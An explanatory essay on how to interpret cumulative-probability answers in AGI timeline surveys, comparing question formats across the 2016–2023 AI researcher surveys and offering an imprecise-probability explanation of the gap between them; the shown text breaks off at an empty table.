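# How to interpret cumulative-probability answers in AGI timeline surveys

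## What the surveys ask and what a cumulative probability says

Surveys about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of work humans can do, usually ask for probabilities rather than a single date. The questions take one of two formats. A *fixed-years question* gives respondents a date, and they estimate the probability that AGI will have arrived by then. A *fixed-probabilities question* gives them a probability, usually 10%, 50% or 90%, and they estimate the date by which AGI will have arrived with that probability.

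Suppose a survey asks one researcher how likely AGI is within 20 years, and asks another how many years it will take for the chance of AGI to reach 50%. The first answers 30%, and the second answers 30 years. The two researchers may hold the same view or very different ones, and we can't tell which from these two answers alone. The same problem arises when a survey team splits hundreds of respondents between the two formats and then publishes one date for all of them.

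### One curve, read in two directions

Both researchers gave a *cumulative probability*, the probability that an event has happened by a given date. This differs from the probability that it happens in one particular year. Someone who assigns a 3% probability to AGI arriving in each of the next ten years has a cumulative probability of 30% by the end of those ten years.

Plotting a person's cumulative probability against the date gives their *cumulative curve*, which statisticians call a cumulative distribution function. If T is the unknown date of arrival, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t). It can only rise or stay level, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Here is an invented example:

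| Years from now | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative probability | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 90% |

A fixed-years question gives the years in the top row and asks for the probabilities in the bottom row. Asked about 10, 20 and 40 years, this person should answer 10%, 30% and 60%. A fixed-probabilities question gives a probability p and asks for F⁻¹(p), the earliest date at which F reaches p. Asked about 10%, 50% and 90%, the same person should answer 10, 30 and 100 years, which are their 10%, 50% and 90% dates. The two researchers above could both hold the beliefs in this table.

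The two readings constrain each other, because F(t) ≥ p exactly when F⁻¹(p) ≤ t. If the curve has reached 50% by year 40, it first reached 50% in year 40 or earlier. If it first reaches 50% in year 30, it is still at 50% or more in year 40, because a cumulative probability never falls. So a person who gives 30 years as their 50% date and a 40% chance of arrival within 40 years has contradicted themselves.

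The rule also applies to groups. Survey teams usually assign respondents to the two formats at random, so both groups should contain about the same mix of curves. If half of one group put their 50% date at 40 years or sooner, about half of the other group should give at least a 50% probability of arrival within 40 years, so that group's median answer should be close to 50%.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* about an ideal forecaster, who has one cumulative curve. The two formats sample different points on that curve but are otherwise "logically equivalent". In that survey and every later one in the series, however, the fixed-years format produced later dates than the other format. In 2023, it put the 50% date about twice as far in the future. The argument for equivalence assumes that each respondent has a single curve and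 reads the answers off it correctly. One proposed explanation for the difference is that people hold a set of distributions rather than just one.

### The researcher surveys

Most of the evidence on how people answer comes from four surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. All four used both formats.

| Survey | Whom the team contacted | Responses (rate) | Usable or reported HLMI answers | Dates in the fixed-years question on HLMI |
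|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two 2015 machine learning conferences | 352 (21%) | 259, before cleaning | 10, 20, 40 years |
| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences in 2018 | 524 (20%) | 289 | 10, 20, 50 years |
| 2022 | A random half of the 2021 authors there | 738 (17%) | 461 | 10, 20, 40 years |
| 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 1,714 | 10, 20, 40 years |

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, report the 2019 survey, for which they also recontacted people from 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report those of 2022 and 2023. The number of respondents in a headline is usually larger than the number behind the forecast, because each person saw only some of the questions. The 40-year point for HLMI began as a mistake in 2016, when the other questions used 50 years, and the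 later teams kept it so that they could compare results. (The 2017 paper gives the dates as 10, 25 and 50 years, which does not match the questionnaire.)

None of these surveys used the term AGI in its main question. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys asked about two events:

- *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
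- *Full automation of labour* (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

For both questions, respondents were to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to set aside work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. But in the questionnaire for the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) from AI Impacts, the research group that ran three of the four surveys, only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption." Before answering the FAOL question, respondents also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then a job they expected to be among the last to be automated.

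If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so a person's cumulative curve for HLMI should never be above their curve for FAOL. Respondents as a group put the HLMI curve far above the FAOL curve, with FAOL arriving decades later. The condition about disruption could explain some of this, since it excludes futures in which war or collapse stops research, but its effect would have to be very large to explain a difference of that size.

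Other surveys use the same initials for easier targets. In the 2019 survey, HLMI stands for "human-level machine intelligence", which exists when machines collectively outperform the median paid human on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an older survey, run in 2012 and 2013 with fixed-probabilities questions only. It asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. These definitions are easy to mix up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attaches Müller and Bostrom's wording to results from the 2023 survey, whose respondents had answered a much more demanding question. Each cumulative curve is for a particular event, and a less demanding event should come earlier even if nobody's view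 of AI progress has changed.

### What a single-number timeline leaves out

Published accounts tend to reduce all this to one year. The 2026 review, for instance, summarizes the 2023 survey's HLMI forecast by its 50% date, 2047. The same pooled curve, which combines many respondents' cumulative curves into one, gave a 10% chance by 2027. The 10% figure may well have mattered more to someone deciding what to prepare for in the near term, and nobody can work it out from the 50% date. A 50% date of 2047 is equally consistent with being nearly sure that HLMI will arrive in the 2040s and with thinking it could plausibly arrive next year or next century.

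The problem is worse in conversation, because people often do not say which number they mean. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* is a short note from April 2026 whose writer first took "two years" to be the mean of the speaker's distribution. But the mean is infinite or undefined for anyone who gives some probability to AGI never arriving. The conditional mean avoids this by counting only the cases in which AGI does arrive. The median, the date at which arrival becomes more likely than not, is another possible reading. The writer guesses that most people mean the median, since forecasting sites and surveys that state their measure commonly use it. One reader replied that they usually mean the mode, the single most likely date, which tends to be earlier.

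These readings can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical respondent might give a 25% chance that AGI arrives in two years, 20% in five, 15% in ten, 20% in forty, and 20% that it never arrives.

| What "my timeline" might mean | Answer |
|---|---|
| Mode | 2 years |
| Median, if AGI arrives at all | 5 years |
| Median | 10 years |
| Mean, if AGI arrives at all | 13.75 years |
| Mean | Infinite or undefined |

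The conditional mean is (0.25 × 2 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.20 × 40) / 0.80. This person could truthfully claim both a two-year timeline and a ten-year timeline.

If a person gives probability q to the event never happening, their cumulative curve levels off at 1 − q. For the person above, it levels off at 80%, so they have a 50% date but no 90% date. If q is above 50%, there is no 50% date either. This matters for survey design because a fixed-probabilities question asks everyone for a 90% date, and anyone who gives "never" more than a 10% chance doesn't have one.

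Müller and Bostrom dealt with this by adding a box marked "never", which 1.2% of respondents ticked for the 10% date, 4.1% for the 50% date, and 16.5% for the 90% date. Ticking it for the 90% date means that the respondent's probability never reaches 90%, not that they think HLMI is impossible. The published averages leave these answers out. If the medians do too, the reported median of 2075 for the 90% date excludes the 28 of 170 respondents who ticked "never" and describes only the other 142. Only about 42% of all respondents would then have had a 90% date of 2075 or earlier.

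The later HLMI questionnaires had no such box, but some people typed "never" or "infinity" into the number field. The 2022 team replaced these answers with the highest number any other respondent had given, and the 2023 team replaced them with 100,000,000 years. Both teams then fitted each person's three answers with a type of curve that must eventually reach 100%. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same type of curve in 2019, warn that this assumption may not strictly match what respondents believe, and that readers should keep it in mind when looking at the far end of the forecast.

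A fixed-years question avoids asking for a date that does not exist, but it does not reveal how likely the event is ever to happen. A researcher who gives 3% to FAOL within 50 years might expect it in 200 years or not at all. The simplest way to find out is to ask for the probability that it will never happen. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, did this for a different event, the existence of an AI system with subjective experience, in a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers. The median probability given to "never" was 10%, and the mean was 29%. Researchers in the fixed-probabilities group could not choose "never" and gave a median 90% date of 2100, even though anyone who put more than 10% on "never" had no 90% date to give. Dreksler and colleagues note that the missing option may have made the dates earlier and less reliable.

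Some newer work reports an event's probability separately from its timing. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports, for one question, that superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) gave a median probability of 80% and a median year of occurrence of 2047. The meaning of such a year depends on whether it assumes that the event happens. If it does, then for a person who gives the event an 80% chance of ever happening, the median year is when their cumulative probability reaches 40%.

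### Uncertainty and disagreement

A respondent's cumulative curve describes how uncertain that person is about when AGI will arrive. Survey results also contain disagreement between respondents, and averaging the answers makes that disagreement easy to confuse with individual uncertainty.

The same average can hide very different opinions. Suppose two researchers, Maya and Tom, each give a 50% chance of HLMI within 15 years. Their average is 50%, and they agree that the outcome is uncertain. If Maya instead gives 95% and Tom gives 5%, their average is still 50%, but both are nearly certain and one of them is badly wrong. It would then be worth asking them for their reasons, whereas they may have nothing to argue about if both say 50%.

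The usual phrasing of results makes it easy to confuse respondents' probabilities with shares of respondents. When Müller and Bostrom report a median 50% date of 2040, the 50% is the probability each respondent had in mind, and the median means that half of those who named a year chose one before 2040 and half chose a later one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters of whom half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. These figures are shares of people and don't show how confident any of them were, though they are easy to misread as a 50% date and a 90% date.

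The band around the pooled HLMI curve reflects sampling error. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because, as Grace and colleagues point out, the sample was larger. The larger sample let them estimate the average view more precisely, but the respondents' forecasts had not converged.

Researchers do not seem to notice how much their forecasts differ. In the 2016 survey, the pooled 50% date for HLMI was 30 years away among respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and 74 years away among those who had studied in North America. Yet according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), more than half of respondents guessed they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date. In 2023, 44% gave that answer, and only 10% thought they disagreed a lot.

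## How much the answers change with the question format

In the 2016 survey, half of the researchers who answered the fixed-probabilities question on HLMI put their 50% date 40 years away or sooner. AI Impacts reports that the other group, who were asked for probabilities at fixed years, gave a median probability of 30% for HLMI within 40 years. That median would have been about 50% if the two formats were equivalent in practice.

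The *format gap* is the difference between the curves that the two kinds of question produce, and it is surprisingly large given how little the wording differs. One version of the questionnaire in AI Impacts (2022) reads "How many years until you expect" a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI existing. The other, the fixed-years format, reads "How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years. The gap is not peculiar to AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that the fixed-years format also produced later dates among workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who answered trial questions before the 2016 survey.

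### The gap in each survey

Grace and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of the format in the 2016 survey, controlling for gender, citations, seniority and the region where respondents had studied. The outcome was the natural logarithm of the number of years until each respondent's 50% date, and the coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.34 (p = 0.044). Dates in that format were therefore about 29% closer (e^−0.34 ≈ 0.71), so a 50% date 40 years away in the other format corresponds to one about 28 years away in the fixed-probabilities format. The region where a respondent had studied made a bigger difference than the format.

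For 2019, Zhang and colleagues report that the fixed-probabilities format made timelines 57% shorter. Their table gives a coefficient of −0.570 on the same logarithmic scale, which converts to a reduction of about 43%, so the published figure seems to be the coefficient read directly as a percentage. They also ask anyone who cites the result to mention that it is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Their regressions tested many possible predictors, and with that many tests, some will look significant by chance.

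The next two surveys allow a simpler comparison, between the years when each group's pooled curve reaches 50%. In 2022, that point was 29 years away for people who gave dates and 46 years away for people who gave probabilities, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* In 2023, Grace and colleagues found 17 and 34 years, or 2040 and 2057.

| Survey | What the figure compares | How much closer the fixed-probabilities dates were |
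|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Individual 50% dates, in a regression | 29% |
| 2019 | Individual 50% dates, in a regression | 43% (published as 57%) |
| 2022 | Pooled 50% dates, 29 and 46 years | 37% |
| 2023 | Pooled 50% dates, 17 and 34 years | 50% |

This table does not establish that the gap is growing, because the measures differ, the 2019 question was about an easier event, and the early estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, run from about 1% to 49% for 2016 and from about 17% to 61% for 2019, so a true effect of 40% would fit both.

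The gap matters most when someone compares surveys that used different formats. Between 2022 and 2023, the pooled 50% date for HLMI came 12 years closer in both formats, from 29 years away to 17 with fixed probabilities and from 46 to 34 with fixed years. A team that used only fixed probabilities in 2022 and only fixed years in 2023 would have found the date moving from 29 years away to 34, and might have reported that researchers had become more sceptical.

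Dreksler and colleagues' 2024 survey also had a fixed-probabilities group, but it asked about a different event, so its dates can't be added to this series.

### What people answered in 2023

The 50% dates above partly depend on how the teams fitted curves to the answers, because nobody in the fixed-years group states a 50% date. The raw answers don't have this problem. Adamczewski (2024) published them for the 2023 survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The ranges in brackets cover the middle 70% of answers, from the 15th to the 85th percentile.

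| Question | HLMI, median (range) | FAOL, median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% | 5 (2–20) | 40 (10–100) |
| Years until 50% | 20 (7–50) | 70 (20–200) |
| Years until 90% | 50 (15–100) | 100 (35–500) |
| Probability within 10 years | 10% (0–50%) | 0% (0–10%) |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% (4–75%) | 2% (0–30%) |
| Probability within 40 years | 50% (10–95%) | Not asked |
| Probability within 50 years | Not asked | 10% (0–60%) |

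Medians are the only usable averages here. The mean date for a 90% chance of HLMI is more than 450,000 years away because the team entered "never" as 100 million years.

For HLMI, the two formats differ by a factor of two at both points where the medians can be compared directly. Respondents asked for dates gave a median of 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. Among respondents asked for probabilities, the median reached 10% only at 10 years and 50% only at 40 years. Their median at 20 years was 30%, whereas half of the first group thought HLMI was at least 50% likely by then. The formats can't be compared this way at 90%, because the second group's median was still 50% on the last date in the question.

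The FAOL answers show a much smaller gap. The first group's median 10% date was 40 years away, and the second group's median probability reached 10% at 50 years. The difference is a quarter rather than a factor of two, and since most people answer in round numbers, 40 and 50 are nearly adjacent answers. The more optimistic respondents in the two groups agree even more closely. About 15% of the first group had a 10% date within 10 years, and about 15% of the second gave at least a 10% probability by then. The 50% dates can't be compared, because the first group's median was 70 years away and the second group answered only for the next 50 years.

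The gap for FAOL was clearer in 2016. Respondents asked for dates gave a median of 50 years for a 10% chance, while those asked for probabilities gave a median of 3% for 50 years. So the two formats may not always agree as closely on FAOL as they did in 2023.

The 2023 question on when machines could replace retail salespeople again produced a large gap between the formats. Adamczewski reports that a 50% date 20 years away was at the 85th percentile of the fixed-probabilities answers, so about 85% of that group gave that date or an earlier one. If the format made no difference, no more than about 15% of the fixed-years group should have given a probability below 50% for 20 years, but at least a quarter gave 30% or less. More than 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave a 90% date less than 50 years away, while the fixed-years group's median probability for 50 years was only 90%.

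### Where the gap shrinks or reverses

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. For these tasks, the gap between question formats is less regular and varies along the cumulative-probability curve.

In the medians that AI Impacts published, 15 of these tasks had a 50% date exactly 10 years away, so we can compare that 50% directly with the other group's probability for 10 years. The other group's probability was below 50% for seven tasks, which is the usual gap, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three. At the 90% level, 16 tasks allow the same kind of comparison, and 14 of them show the gap, often a large one. For laundry, the median 90% date was 10 years away, but the other group gave only a 55% chance of success by then.

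The same thing happened with some occupations. For truck drivers, both formats put the 50% date at 10 years. The group that gave dates reached 90% at 20 years, but the median for the group that gave probabilities was only 75% at that point. *Chance date bias* describes the curves from the fixed-years format as "a little flatter", which fits these cases better than calling them simply later.

At least one task showed the opposite pattern. For translating a newly discovered language using a single bilingual document, the fixed-years group gave slightly higher probabilities at 10 and 50 years than the other group's answers implied. In both formats, the median answers put a 50% chance at 20 years.

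In 2019, Zhang and colleagues changed the dates in the fixed-years questions on tasks from 10, 20 and 50 years to 1, 5 and 10 years, and the gap largely disappeared. In the fixed-probabilities format, nine tasks had a median 50% date of exactly 5 or 10 years. For six of them, the fixed-years group's probability by that date was above 50%, the reverse of the usual pattern. For laundry, one of the six, the median 50% date was 10 years away, but the fixed-years group's median probability reached 50% at 5 years and 80% at 10.

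This suggests that the dates in a question affect the answers, which matters for several explanations of the gap. But the evidence is weak, because only 11 to 25 people answered about each of these nine tasks in each format. The event also changed, from a task being feasible to someone achieving it and making it public.

AI Impacts has described the evidence from 2016 both as "modest" and as "very robust". "Very robust" seems fair for HLMI, especially now that later surveys have found the same thing. For near-term tasks, "modest" is more accurate, except at the 90% level.

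### One format per person

Each respondent to these surveys saw only one question format, so the gap between formats is a difference between two random groups of people. It doesn't show that individual researchers contradict themselves about AI timelines. In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half of the respondents to each format and kept them in it for the whole survey to avoid confusing them.

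Because respondents were randomly assigned to a question format, a gap as large as the one for HLMI in 2023 must come mostly from the format. Skipped questions can't explain much of it. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered even the most frequently skipped question.

The data don't show how the effect varies between individuals. Almost everyone might give dates twice as far away if they switched formats, or many people might answer consistently while others shifted a great deal. Either pattern would produce a gap between the groups, and researchers could only tell them apart by asking the same people both questions.

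In 2019, Zhang and colleagues matched the HLMI answers of 49 people with those the same people had given in 2016, but each person had the same format both times, so the comparison can't show how one person's answers change with the format. The results do show that even a trend over time can depend on the format. Among the 27 people who gave dates, the median 50% date went from 47 years away to 40. Among the 22 who gave probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. The first group seemed to have become slightly more optimistic about AI progress, and the second clearly less optimistic. Only the second change was statistically significant (p = 0.03, against p = 0.86 for the first), and with so few people, neither is strong evidence about researchers in general.

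The answers also depend on which questions appear together. Katja Grace, lead author of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, has observed that people asked only for a 10% date give consistently different answers from people also asked for 50% and 90% dates. She has tried this only with AI-related events, and did not say in which direction the answers moved or by how much. If adding two questions changes the 10% date, comparing formats is harder because the fixed-probabilities format has no single 10% date to use. The effect also occurs within one format, so the difference between naming dates and naming probabilities would not explain it alone.

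None of this shows which format gives better forecasts. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on that in the forecasting literature, so they averaged over the two.

### The larger gap between tasks and occupations

The choice of event changed the answers even more than the format did. In 2023 the pooled 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, although machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. This gap was 69 years, compared with 17 years between the two formats for HLMI. FAOL was almost four times as far away as HLMI, while changing the format only doubled the distance. The gap between the two events was also large in earlier surveys, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

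The question format can't be responsible for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers, because the gap appears in both formats. Among people who gave dates in 2023, the median date for a 10% chance was 5 years away for HLMI and 40 years away for FAOL. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the difference. Possible causes include the condition about disruption in the HLMI question, the series of jobs before the FAOL question, and respondents not seeing occupations as collections of tasks. Another difference in wording makes the result harder to explain, because FAOL should arrive earlier if it requires only that people *could* build the machines, while HLMI requires machines that can do the work.

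Asking about a series of jobs first probably changes the answers a good deal. In 2016, the median 10%, 50% and 90% dates were 50, 100 and 200 years away for the late-automated job that respondents named, and 50, 90 and 200 years away for FAOL. Many of them seem to have carried over the date they had just given for the hardest job they could think of. People who went straight to the HLMI question had not been asked to think of such a job, and their median 50% date was 40 years away. This was even earlier than the 50 years that the other respondents gave for automating just one occupation, AI researcher.

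A third question in the 2023 survey asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they joined it. Grace and colleagues extrapolated from that rate of progress and got a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But each forecast covers only one area, and the last area to reach human level could take far longer than the median one.

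## Reading the answers as the edges of a set of distributions

One explanation of the format gap is that respondents often have a set of probability distributions in mind rather than a single cumulative curve, and that the two formats draw answers from opposite edges of that set. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Survey advice* (2022), a list of lessons from running surveys, suggested this and repeated it in a short post, *Imprecise Probability I*.

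If this is right, a researcher could answer both questions carefully and appear to contradict themselves without having made a mistake. Neither format would be biased. The idea relies on the theory of imprecise probability, so assessing it requires a few definitions.

### Belief without a single distribution

Ordinary probability theory represents the strength of a belief with a single number, but the exact number can be hard to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of someone who puts a 75% chance on global mean surface temperature having risen by more than four degrees by 2080. They would struggle to explain why they hadn't chosen 74.97%.

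Lack of evidence is a bigger problem than rounding. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and we know nothing about another coin. Most people would give both a 50% chance of landing heads. The estimate for the first coin is based on the hundred tosses, while the estimate for the second only reflects that we have no reason to favour either side. Imprecise probability represents this difference by assigning exactly 50% to the tested coin and the whole range from 0% to 100% to the unknown one.

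AGI timelines can pose a similar problem to the unknown coin. When a hypothetical survey respondent, Lena, extrapolates from recent AI progress, she gets a distribution with a 50% date 17 years away. When she considers obstacles that could slow progress, she gets one with a 50% date 34 years away. She finds both acceptable and has no idea how much weight to give each. These are her *candidate distributions*.

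The philosopher Isaac Levi called a set of this kind a *credal set*. It is usually defined as convex and closed, so it also contains every weighted average of the candidates and any distribution that they approach as a limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion and the whole committee represents what the person believes.

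The *lower probability* of an event is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the highest. If the distributions are P₁, P₂ and so on, the lower probability of an event A is minᵢ Pᵢ(A) and the upper probability is maxᵢ Pᵢ(A).

These numbers can also be read as betting prices, as Miranda explains in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, which summarizes the work of the statistician Peter Walley. If a bet pays $100 when HLMI arrives within 20 years, Lena's lower probability gives the highest price she would pay for it, and her upper probability gives the lowest price at which she would sell it. Her candidates give HLMI a 33.5% and a 55.8% chance of arriving by then, so she would buy the bet below $33.50 and sell it above $55.80. At prices in between, such as $45, she would do neither.

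Someone with a single distribution has one fair price and will always take one side of a bet or the other. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti's justification of ordinary probability assumes that everyone is like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* describes how C.A.B. Smith questioned the assumption in 1961 and how Walley later built a full theory without it. In that theory, the gap between Lena's two prices isn't irrational.

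Her lower probability that HLMI will *not* arrive within 20 years is 44.2%, which is 100% minus her upper probability that it will. Her lower probabilities for arrival (33.5%) and non-arrival (44.2%) add up to only 77.7%. The remaining 22.3 percentage points are the gap between her lower and upper probabilities of arrival.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people think this way. In a problem due to Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single distribution can justify both choices, because preferring red to blue implies that red is more likely than blue, and preferring "not red" to "not blue" implies the opposite. Lower probabilities fit both choices, since they are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3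 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue".

Some experiments, though, have found this pattern to be rarer than psychologists usually assume. Another possible explanation for it is that people suspect anyone offering them a bet of knowing more than they do. The participants in these experiments also weren't forecasting technology.

Most of the philosophical literature is about what a rational person should believe, whereas a survey designer needs to know what respondents have in mind. Levi drew a distinction that helps here. Lena might have one curve but be unable to see it clearly, or she might have looked carefully and concluded that her evidence doesn't support any single curve. A better question might recover her curve in the first case. In the second, she has no single curve to recover, but she will still give a single number if the question requires one.

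### Upper and lower curves

To make the example exact, let both of Lena's candidates have the form F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where t is the number of years from now and m is the number of years until the probability reaches 50%. The probability that HLMI still hasn't arrived halves every m years. Each year, if HLMI hasn't arrived yet, it has the same chance of arriving, about 4% if m is 17 and about 2% if m is 34.

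| | 17-year candidate | 34-year candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability within 10 years | 33.5% | 18.4% |
| Probability within 20 years | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Probability within 40 years | 80.4% | 55.8% |
| 10% date | 2.6 years | 5.2 years |
| 50% date | 17 years | 34 years |
| 90% date | 56.5 years | 113 years |

The dates come from solving F(t) = p for t, which gives t = −m log₂(1 − p).

Lena's *upper curve* shows the highest cumulative probability among the candidates at each date, and her *lower curve* shows the lowest. In this example, the 17-year candidate is the upper curve and the 34-year candidate is the lower curve at every date, because the two never cross.

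Risk analysts call this construction a *probability box*, or p-box. *Probability boxes on totally preordered spaces for multivariate modelling* (Troffaes and Destercke, 2011) defines it as a pair of cumulative distribution functions, one never above the other. On a graph, the upper curve is the left edge of the box and the lower curve is the right edge.

Each edge limits both probabilities and dates. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) points out that the left edge gives the highest probability for each value on the horizontal axis and also the lowest value for each probability. For timelines, this means the curve with the highest probabilities also has the earliest dates. A presentation published by SIPTA, the society for research on imprecise probability, gives an example of a box in which the chance of a value of 15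 or less is between 0% and 25%, and the 95th percentile is between 40 and 70.

The reason is the rule that links the two question formats for an ordinary curve, F(t) ≥ p exactly when F⁻¹(p) ≤ t. The upper curve has reached p by year t if at least one candidate has, which is the same as saying that the earliest of the candidates' dates for p is no later than t. The lower curve has reached p by year t only if every candidate has, so the latest of their dates is what counts. In symbols:

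- The upper curve, maxᵢ Fᵢ(t), reaches p at the date minᵢ Fᵢ⁻¹(p).
- The lower curve, minᵢ Fᵢ(t), reaches p at the date maxᵢ Fᵢ⁻¹(p).

So the minimum *date* belongs to the upper curve and the minimum *probability* belongs to the lower one. The proposal depends on this pairing, which is easy to reverse by mistake.

Lena's credal set contains infinitely many blends of her two candidates, but none of them falls outside the edges set by those candidates. If a blend gives weight w to the 17-year candidate and 1 − w to the 34-year candidate, its cumulative probability at any date is the same weighted average of their two probabilities. At 20 years, that average is between 33.5% and 55.8%. Every blend also reaches 50% between years 17 and 34, because both candidates are below 50% before year 17 and both have reached it by year 34. Miranda notes that, in general, adding all the weighted averages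 of a set's members leaves the set's lower and upper probabilities unchanged.

Requiring the set to be closed matters only when there are infinitely many candidates. If Lena accepted every value of m above 17 but not 17 itself, her candidates' 50% dates would get arbitrarily close to 17 years without reaching it. Closing the set adds the distribution with m = 17, so the minimum exists.

Philosophers disagree about whether the averages belong in the set. Levi included them because he thought that, for someone torn between two distributions, they have "all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* notes that he never made his reasons very clear. The upper and lower curves are the same with or without the averages.

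If Lena could settle on weights, she could replace the set with a single distribution. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* recommends something like this, arguing that people should respond to lasting expert disagreement about AI timelines with one broad distribution. With equal weights, Lena's 50% date would be 23.6 years away and her probability of HLMI within 20 years would be 44.6%. Her distribution would be wider than either a confident short forecast or a confident long one, but both question formats would still recover it. Under the proposal, then, wide uncertainty about the date produces a format gap only in people who have not settled on weights.

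### The proposal

According to the commenter, someone who names a date for a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of AGI is implicitly saying that at least one of their distributions gives that probability. Someone who names a probability for a given year considers all of their distributions and reports the minimum. As formulas:

- Reported date for probability p = minᵢ Fᵢ⁻¹(p)
- Reported probability for year t = minᵢ Fᵢ(t)

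The date formula assumes, unlike the original wording, that the person names the earliest date when several would do. Without that assumption, Lena could truthfully name any date from 17 to 34 years away for a 50% chance, because some blend of her candidates has its 50% date there. For instance, a blend with 42% of the weight on the 17-year candidate reaches 50% in about 25 years.

The commenter seems to intend this, since they say the date question asks for the "worst case" and the probability question asks for the "best case". These labels fit the formulas only if early arrival counts as unfavourable. The post adds that this does not prove what causes the gap and is "just a possible explanation".

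With Lena's candidates, the formulas produce a format gap of about the right size. When asked for dates, she reads them off her upper curve and gives 2.6, 17 and 56.5 years. When asked for probabilities, she reads them off her lower curve and gives 18.4%, 33.5% and 55.8% for 10, 20 and 40 years. The next table compares these numbers with the HLMI answers from the 2023 survey, using Adamczewski's published medians and means.

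| | Lena, under the proposal | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% date | 2.6 years | 5 years | Not usable |
| 50% date | 17 years | 20 years | Not usable |
| 90% date | 56.5 years | 50 years | Not usable |
| Probability within 10 years | 18.4% | 10% | 18.3% |
| Probability within 20 years | 33.5% | 30% | 34.7% |
| Probability within 40 years | 55.8% | 50% | 54.6% |

Lena's probabilities are within about one percentage point of the 2023 means at all three dates, but this is very weak evidence for the proposal.

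The main problem is that the values of m are the 50% dates of the same survey's two pooled curves. The fixed-years pooled curve is an average of curves fitted to individual answers, so it has to pass close to the average answers. Lena's lower curve reaches 50% at 34 years, so it can hardly be far from 54.6% at 40. The matches at 10 and 20 years depend more on the assumed shape of the curve. They show that the mean answers look roughly like a constant 2% chance per year, but not why people gave those answers.

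The comparison also leaves some room to choose the average that fits best. Lena's answers match the mean probabilities well but the medians less closely, particularly at 10 years. For dates, only the medians are useful for comparison, because even the mean 10% date was 41 years away, about eight times the median.

An average over hundreds of people is not anyone's belief. Lena resembles the mean of the respondents, but their answers varied so widely that very few of them may be like her.

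The same numbers could come from people with no credal set. Suppose someone has a single curve with a 50% date about 24 years away. When asked for dates, they understate the number of years by a factor of √2 (about 1.4). When asked for probabilities, they answer as if HLMI were further away by the same factor. Their answers are identical to Lena's, so data on the two formats can't show whether a person switches between two curves or distorts one curve in two directions.

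### Why the edges have to switch

Under this proposal, the gap arises because people use the upper curve in one format and the lower curve in the other. If they used the same curve in both, there would be no gap.

Suppose Lena is cautious, and her answer of p by year t means that every candidate gives at least p by then. This is the *minimum-probability reading*. Her answers to the fixed-years question are still 18.4%, 33.5% and 55.8%. But her answers to the fixed-probabilities question are now 5.2, 34 and 113 years, because each is the time her slowest candidate takes to reach the given probability. All six answers are on the lower curve, so the two formats agree.

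She might instead state any probability that at least one candidate supports. Her dates would then be 2.6, 17 and 56.5 years, and her probabilities would be 33.5%, 55.8% and 80.4%. All six answers are on the upper curve, and again there is no gap.

| How Lena chooses her answers | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | Probability within 10, 20 and 40 years | Format gap |
|---|---|---|---|
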